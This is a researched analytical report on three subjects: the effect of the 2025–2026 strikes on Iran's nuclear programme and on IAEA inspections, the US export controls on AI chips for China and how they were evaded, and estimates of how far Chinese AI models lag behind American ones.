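Some of these figures describe the whole programme and others a single bomb. The intelligence agencies' estimates come from anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. Before the strikes, the agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, a delay of about half a year. Iran might need several years to replace its plants, but it could still make one bomb much sooner because it already had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent used in weapons.

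A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By May, two months of war had not changed the agencies' estimate that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. The Americans had concentrated on conventional forces and industry, and few large nuclear targets were left that aircraft could easily destroy. If Iran had started on a bomb straight after the strikes of June 2025, it would have finished between March and June 2026 on that estimate. The agencies left their estimate unchanged, which suggests that they had seen no sign of such an effort.

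### What inspectors can still see

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA soon after the June 2025 strikes. In September 2026, the IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. As of that November, inspectors had recently been able to visit only the Bushehr power station, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

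Iran's enriched uranium is the most important thing inspectors cannot see. On 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this figure, which news reports still repeat, does not describe the present stock. The IAEA believed that about half of the material was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it has not been able to check. It cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of the uranium to a weapons programme, though this does not prove that Iran has done so.

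The bombing also prevented an inspection. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning. Seventeen months later, Weiss (2026) reported in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or what condition it was in.

Satellite images make up for some of the access inspectors have lost. Grossi told the Security Council in late October 2026 that the agency had identified no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. But satellites cannot show what happens underground. At Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex about two kilometres from Natanz that the United States did not bomb in June 2025, images from 2026 show more road traffic than ever before. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Iran : Trump désigne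 Pickaxe Mountain comme cible* (2026), analysts cannot tell from the images whether Iran has installed centrifuges there. Iran denies any nuclear activity at the site, and Trump said on 26 November that the United States had seen no "real activity" there but would hit the site first if strikes resumed.

Iran has a military reason to keep inspectors away. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said in November that the inspectors probably wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Whatever the IAEA intends, its damage reports would help anyone planning another attack. Gharibabadi ruled out access until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. Two weeks later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections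 while it refused to condemn the strikes.

Without inspectors, the United States and Israel may have less warning of an Iranian bomb, even though Iran now needs longer to build one. Suppose that before June 2025 inspectors would have noticed within a month that Iran had begun enriching its stock to weapons grade. A bomb would have taken three to six months, which would have left two to five months to respond. The catch-up time is now nine months to a year, but if Iran did the work in an unmonitored tunnel, the first warning might come after most of that time had passed.

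### The wider record

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombers missed or their commanders did not know where the important facilities were.

The peacetime result rests on very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Scholars still dispute the effect of the Iraqi strike. The study identifies a plausible pattern in which attacks delayed programmes most when the target was still far from having a bomb. Such early attacks are also the hardest to justify under international law.

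In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps applied these findings to Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than it seemed from the news, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had enough skilled people to rebuild quickly. The 2025 strikes damaged the known plants more thoroughly than they had implied, and Iran has not visibly rebuilt them. But the missing uranium and the unlocated plant at Isfahan are the kind of unknowns they described.

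### Equipment, specialists and intentions

The losses that are easiest to count, buildings and machines, are often also the easiest to replace. Within about a year, Iran had made up for the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet. The plants bombed in 2025 are a heavier loss, but the uranium they had already enriched could be moved beforehand or stored underground, just as a copy of an AI model's weights could survive the destruction of the data centre that trained it. Iran would still need working centrifuges to finish enriching the uranium, but far fewer than it needed to produce the stock.

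Specialists take longer to replace than plants. Israel said that it had killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. No published estimate separates the effect of these deaths from that of the damage to the plants, and outsiders cannot tell how many colleagues could take over the work. Counting only the dead can also mislead, because a state may bring in other specialists after an attack. The Osirak raid in Iraq killed one French technician, and afterwards Saddam brought his best physicist back from prison.

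An attack can also change how much a government wants a bomb, which may affect when it gets one more than the losses from the attack do. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect depends on how advanced the country's nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear industry may decide that starting again is too expensive, and Syria gave up after losing its suspected reactor. A state that can already produce bomb material has more to build on and a new reason to want a deterrent. She warned in 2011 that attacking Iran could lead it to acquire a weapon sooner.

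There is no public evidence so far that Iran has decided to build nuclear weapons. It still says it does not want them, though Iran International reported in *Tasnim says US targeted civilian boats, denies speedboat were hit* that some people in Iran have called for a change of policy since June 2025. In July 2026, Press TV reported in *CIA assessment admits US aggression against Iran has failed* that American intelligence did not expect strikes to make Iran give up its nuclear programme. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state and has an interest in publicising such a judgement, but the judgement is consistent with what Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraq.

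She advised following any strike with an offer that addressed the target's security fears. The United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal in June 2026 and began negotiating a permanent one, but by late November the talks had stalled. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying proposals between the two sides, according to Rai (2026), in *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*.

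## American controls on chips for China, 2015–2026

The United States has tried to slow Chinese computing through export controls. In early 2015 the Commerce Department refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a machine in Guangzhou that had topped the world ranking of supercomputers since 2013. American officials believed that the centres running such machines were doing nuclear weapons work. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It used about 41,000 Chinese-designed processors, was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2, and stayed on top for two years.

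The American refusal can't have started work on the Chinese processor that appeared little more than a year later, though it may have brought that work more money. A processor takes years to design, and Chinese engineers had already built a supercomputer around an earlier member of the same family in 2011. The refusal did delay Tianhe-2's upgrade by two or three years, and the upgrade used Chinese accelerator chips.

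A supercomputer was also a fairly easy goal for a state programme. It needed tens of thousands of chips for one customer, who could write software specially for them. Chinese AI companies want hundreds of thousands of chips, and most of these companies rely on software from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. BIS also limited what American citizens could do for Chinese chip factories and claimed authority over foreign products made with certain American technology. The United States imposed these rules alone, whereas CoCom's members had agreed on their Cold War lists. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on chipmaking machines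 in 2023.

Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* traces the chip controls to a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Officials can't tell from that goal when the lead is large enough.

The 2022 limits covered AI chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept the processing power, slowed the links, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), along with a companion rule on chipmaking machines. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density, which compares a chip's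 processing power with its size. But China kept the chips it had already bought, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the model it released in December 2024 on H800s.

The October 2023 rules also extended licensing to more than 40 countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that fell just under the new limits. BIS had also left a larger gap, because its rules covered chip sales but did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold a Chinese company time on them.

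In December 2024 BIS targeted supplies for Chinese-made chips. It restricted more chipmaking equipment and added over 140 organisations to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. It also banned sales to China of *high-bandwidth memory*, the very fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

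| Rule | Main restriction | Way round it | How long that way stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | AI chips with high performance and fast links | Chips with slower links | One year |
| October 2023 | AI chips above new limits on performance and density | The weaker H20 | 18 months, then again from July 2025 |
| October 2023 | Sales to Chinese companies anywhere | Renting chips abroad | Three years |
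| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment | Stockpiles, smuggling and slower memory | Still open in 2026 |

### The reversals of 2025

In its last days the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set quotas for many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS still warned that training a model for a Chinese company could be a sign of forbidden military use, and that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American rules.

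BIS did not replace the rule for a year and a half, and some sellers were unsure what still applied, including whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia could buy advanced chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that such purchases have required a licence since 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

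Washington banned the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July, according to Quartz's *Nvidia reportedly paused production on H20 chip for China*. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the chip, which left 700,000 of them idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. The American ban still changed how Chinese companies worked. Patria.cz's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report, describes Alibaba and ByteDance moving more of their training to data centres in South-East Asia after April. DeepSeek, which had a large stock of Nvidia chips, continued training in China.

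In November 2025 BIS suspended for one year a new rule that extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20.

### Who is holding back the H200

News reports have blamed Washington, Beijing and Nvidia in turn for the small number of H200s in China. Washington's position is the easiest to establish. On 13 January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put Trump's announcement into effect. The legal text, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse a licence for such a chip with a case-by-case review.

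Nvidia could sell H200s to China under strict conditions. According to the Federal Register, it could send China and Macau no more than half as many as it sold for use in the United States, and buyers had to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Washington then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

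Chinese customs began blocking Nvidia's H200 chips within days. Makers of H200 parts stopped production in January, according to a Financial Times account relayed in Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

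In August Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre processors sold to China, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there that quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was "no longer shipping" them. She did not say whether the halt was permanent and, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes, gave no reason for it.

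Washington has allowed sales of H200 chips to China since January 2026, but Beijing kept most of the chips out, and Nvidia has not been sending more since November. The evidence about Beijing is the weakest because it comes from unnamed people, and the Chinese ministries did not comment. But a shortage of American licences would not explain why so many chips got as far as Hong Kong. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, who also thinks China had largely refused delivery before Nvidia stopped.

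### Where China's computing power comes from

The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips a fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. That leaves a little over half for Chinese-made chips and American chips that Chinese companies bought legally. Before the latest rule, the institute expected the rented share to reach a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. 80,000 Hours expected American chips, however obtained, to provide about two-thirds of the total by then.

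Chinese companies also get around the rules through some of their legal purchases. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards to use for AI. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and they fall just under the export limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over three million of one such model, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

The smuggled share is the least certain figure because smugglers hide their sales. One network replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand. It smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of chips.

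Prices suggest that smuggling has fallen far short of demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, a newer generation that the US has never allowed China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. Rising demand would also push prices up, so these figures can't show how much of the increase is due to enforcement.

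Enforcement in transit countries seems to have worked at least once. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia's government began requiring permits to export AI chips. China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries, and Chinese companies could still rent servers in Malaysia.

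Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia, which American officials treated as legal at the time. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the same company is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips into China, which would have been illegal. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, faced criticism because his department had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

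The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on banned Blackwell chips, but they cannot show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule aimed mainly at renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three routes that BIS tried to close.

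The first is remote access. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume the seller knew.

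The second route is diversion through third countries. BIS now requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. The third route is for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. BIS has made it harder for those factories to treat such a chip as uncontrolled.

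BIS set the threshold for remote access at 12 million units of *total processing performance*. A chip's total processing performance is the most operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre can give Chinese companies remote access to at most 757 H100s without a licence.

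| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This threshold is low compared with what Chinese companies have been renting. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If each server had the usual eight chips, and the chips were H100s, the 2,400 chips totalled 38 million, more than three times the threshold. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer receive 26.9 million a year without a licence. A company could try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of several centres, but BIS combines the totals of centres that share work, and chips that can't share work are of little use for training one large model.

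The most obvious gap is that the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips were never exported. BIS also exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The controls still depend on data centres knowing who their customers are, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told the Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

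The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules. BIS had also asked Congress for a law giving it this power, which Congress has not passed. BIS now says that since 2023 exporters have needed a licence for chips going to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the capacity. On that reading, the rules already covered part of the three-year gap, but BIS did not act on it while the data centres were being built.

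### First effects on Chinese companies

The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Most of the delays that Chinese companies attribute to the rule are therefore still forecasts.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its November target for releasing its next main model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the project told Reuters that this was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On this account, the rule did not cause the November delay, but it might add a few months.

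Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects to suffer more because it rents most of its computing power abroad. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If it lost all its overseas access, it would expect at least a year between releases instead of six months, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. That delay of about half a year would roughly equal Chinese developers' current lag behind American ones. Moonshot has not lost all access, though it gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and has been looking for capacity in Europe.

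Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later. He said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba is moving more of its training to chips from its subsidiary T-Head, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Neither company has said how many months it expects to lose, and both are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips.

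The smaller companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai all lose money and need new models to attract investors, so a long delay could threaten their survival.

All these companies have reasons to slant what they say. Executives whose AI model is late may prefer to blame the US government, while suppliers want to reassure customers. The Chinese chip designers Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame said business was proceeding as planned, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Investors seem to have been less sure, since shares in Iluvatar and two other designers, Biren and MetaX, fell to their lowest prices since listing.

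Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that limits on distillation delay updates to existing models because they slow post-training. He says limits on rented chips delay new flagship models by slowing the long first stage of training, which needs the most computing power. If he is right, most of the November rule's effect will appear during 2027.

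### Machines and memory

Chinese companies are closer to American ones in designing AI chips than in making them. Because a design is information, engineers can revise and test it on a computer, and an export ban cannot take it away. Making the chips requires machines that only a few companies in the world can build, and staff who know from experience how to keep them running. China struggled for decades with the same kind of problem in building fighter engines.

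The hardest chipmaking machine to replace is the lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength can print the finest patterns. The American and Dutch governments have kept these machines out of China since 2019. SMIC, the state-backed company that makes Huawei's processors, has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes time and can introduce errors that lower the *yield*, the share of chips that work. SMIC still cannot make the most advanced chips and is adding capacity slowly, partly because it has trouble getting equipment.

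In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The team, which included former ASML employees, had finished it early that year. The prototype could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial chips.

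Chinese engineers should be faster, because they know the method works and some of them have worked on ASML's machines. But the machine has not yet solved the problem. On 30 November 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted a Chinese industry expert who still named the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck.

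Memory may be the tighter limit for now. CXMT, a Chinese memory company, has started making HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026. For the rest, it depended on stockpiles, smuggled memory or slower substitutes. When the stockpiles run out, Huawei could have finished processors without enough memory for them.

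### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Huang has long argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Some evidence supports this. Huawei took a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about twice its share two years earlier, according to a Chinese broker. UBS, a Swiss bank, thinks that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

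A forecast of market share, however, is a poor guide to how much computing power China will have. Suppose Chinese customers bought 100 equally powerful AI chips in 2025, 40 Chinese and 60 foreign. If foreign sales stayed at 60, Chinese companies would have to sell 540 chips to reach a 90 percent share, over 13 times as many as before. If foreign sales fell to 10, they would need to sell only 90, and China would buy 100 chips in total, as it did in 2025. UBS's figure is consistent with both outcomes, but China's AI developers would be much better off in the first.

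Production figures suggest a result well short of the first outcome. SMIC's total capacity, across all kinds of chips, grew by about 10 percent in the year to September 2026. SMIC could still increase its output of AI processors much faster by making fewer other chips, but it would need the right machines, and the processors would need memory. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

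Beijing's conduct also weakens Huang's argument. It discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and kept out most H200s in 2026, both times after Washington had allowed the sales. Chinese officials also considered requiring companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). China's leaders evidently agree with Huang that keeping Nvidia out helps Chinese chipmakers, and they are willing to do so themselves. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have nearly 800 times the computing power that a foreign data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

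The objection is stronger against bans on chips than against bans on chipmaking machines and memory. A chip ban gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while a ban on lithography machines makes it harder for them to serve those customers. The machine ban also creates demand for Chinese machines, and the Shenzhen prototype suggests that this demand will eventually produce some. If the prototype leads to working chips in 2028 or 2030, the ban that began in 2019 will have held for about a decade.

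An earlier test will come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that it would be clear in 2027 whether systems built on Chinese chips can sustain long training runs and produce models close to the best Western ones. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones at first, but China's AI industry to become less vulnerable to American controls later.

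## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and why

The best Chinese AI models of 2026 perform about as well as the best American models of half a year earlier. Researchers disagree about how Chinese developers keep the lag so short even though they have a small fraction of the Americans' computing power. The more Chinese developers depend on American models, the more a slowdown in American development would slow them too.

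### The lag in months

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines the results of many tests into one score per model. Chinese models have trailed American ones on this score by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and put the model's lag at about eight months (CAISI 2026), although DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on a test of science questions, so the disagreement seems to come mostly from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its list of nine tests in advance, and two of them used questions that were not public, which makes it hard for developers to train for them. On one of these two, which requires a model to rewrite programs in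 another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a shorter lag. Leading Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimated a lag of four months.

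On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) called it one of the largest open-weight models ever. On Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at programming the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general ranking.

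Success in one ranking can be misleading. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had led a world ranking of *agentic coding*, in which a model carries out long programming jobs by itself, but CAISI (2026) judged it to be behind the American frontier overall. K3 was weaker at hacking than at building websites, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest American models.

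American companies released stronger models in the autumn. On 27 November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also cited an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind.

| Estimate by | Chinese models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
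| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| UK AISI, mid-2026, cited by NDTV | Leading open-weight models | 4–7 |
| Mozilla, 2026, cited by Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models | 4 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026, cited by Ahmed | GLM 5.3 | 6–7 |

These estimates use different tests, so small differences between them mean little. K3 probably brought the lag close to the bottom of its usual range, but by November the lag was near its average again.

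### Why a small gap can be a long lag

In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. News reports such as Rogelberg's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026) concluded that China had almost caught up. The figure comes from scores on Arena. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 in March and a ByteDance model scored 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the ByteDance model's score.

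That percentage has no real meaning, because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent without any model getting better or worse. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means that voters should prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that voters prefer GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, its smaller and cheaper version, by roughly the same margin. Yet such small models do much worse than their larger versions on some other tests. People who compare answers to everyday questions often can't tell which model would do better on a hard problem.

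Percentages of correct answers can mislead too, and CAISI's method shows why. CAISI borrows a technique from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then converts abilities into points, so that a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, which produces these results:

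| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.8% | 2 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 10% | 58% | 48 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the two models would score almost level on an easy test and far apart on a hard one. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both scored 96 percent on a 2024 mathematics contest for high-school students, but on a set of hacking puzzles GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and DeepSeek's model scored 32 percent.

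Converting a gap in scores into months also requires knowing how fast the leader improves. If American scores on a test rise by 3 percent every six months, a gap of 3 percent is a lag of six months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. A single new model can change such a figure a lot, so the drop does not mean that China made up a third of its lag in a month. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro's index score was 28 percent below Fable 5.2's, while Epoch still put GLM 5.3 only six to seven months behind.

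### Models that nobody outside has tested

Epoch and CAISI compare models that companies have released. American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average for this reason, which would make the true lag about nine months. The two months are ChinaTalk's own estimate, and outsiders have few ways to check it.

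Training for tests may also hide some of the lag. Epoch AI warns that models trained on another model's answers are more likely to do well on a few well-known tests but worse in general. If Chinese developers commonly train models this way, public tests understate the lag. CAISI's estimate of eight months, which rests partly on private questions, is longer than most others.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, persuaded many people that China had caught up. Four months earlier OpenAI had previewed o1, the first *reasoning model*, meaning one that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. R1 worked in a similar way and did about as well as o1 in mathematics. It scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a competition for American school students, and 97.3 percent on a larger set of problems called MATH. It scored 71.5 percent on difficult science questions,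 a few points below o1. In February it briefly drew level with the top American model on Arena.

Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips after DeepSeek reportedly spent only $6 million on training. American companies were spending tens of millions. The $6 million was the estimated price of renting chips to train V3, the model that DeepSeek then developed into R1. It left out the further training that produced R1, along with earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying chips. Experiments usually cost more than the final training run. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

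Even so, DeepSeek used its chips efficiently. Epoch researchers estimate that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though they call the o1 figure speculative. R1 also appeared at a favourable time, when reasoning was a new method that improved models far more than most innovations do. Several companies worked out how to use it within months of o1's release.

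OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models and, according to Just Security, claimed that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models and got round OpenAI's access restrictions. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, reports that a US House committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation for both V3 and R1. It adds that DeepSeek's model often identified itself as ChatGPT. That is weak evidence of distillation, because a model can pick up the name from the large amount of ChatGPT text on the internet.

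Distillation cannot easily explain how R1 learned to reason, because OpenAI did not show users o1's full reasoning. Knowing that the method worked may have been enough to get DeepSeek and others to pursue it. A small academic team similarly came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although the company had made only limited information public.

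### What 16 times the compute should be worth

The Institute for Progress, the Washington think-tank that estimated China's rented and smuggled computing power, has also calculated how far behind Chinese developers would be if only compute mattered. According to ChinaTalk, the institute starts from an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lag close to the one Epoch measures. 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips.

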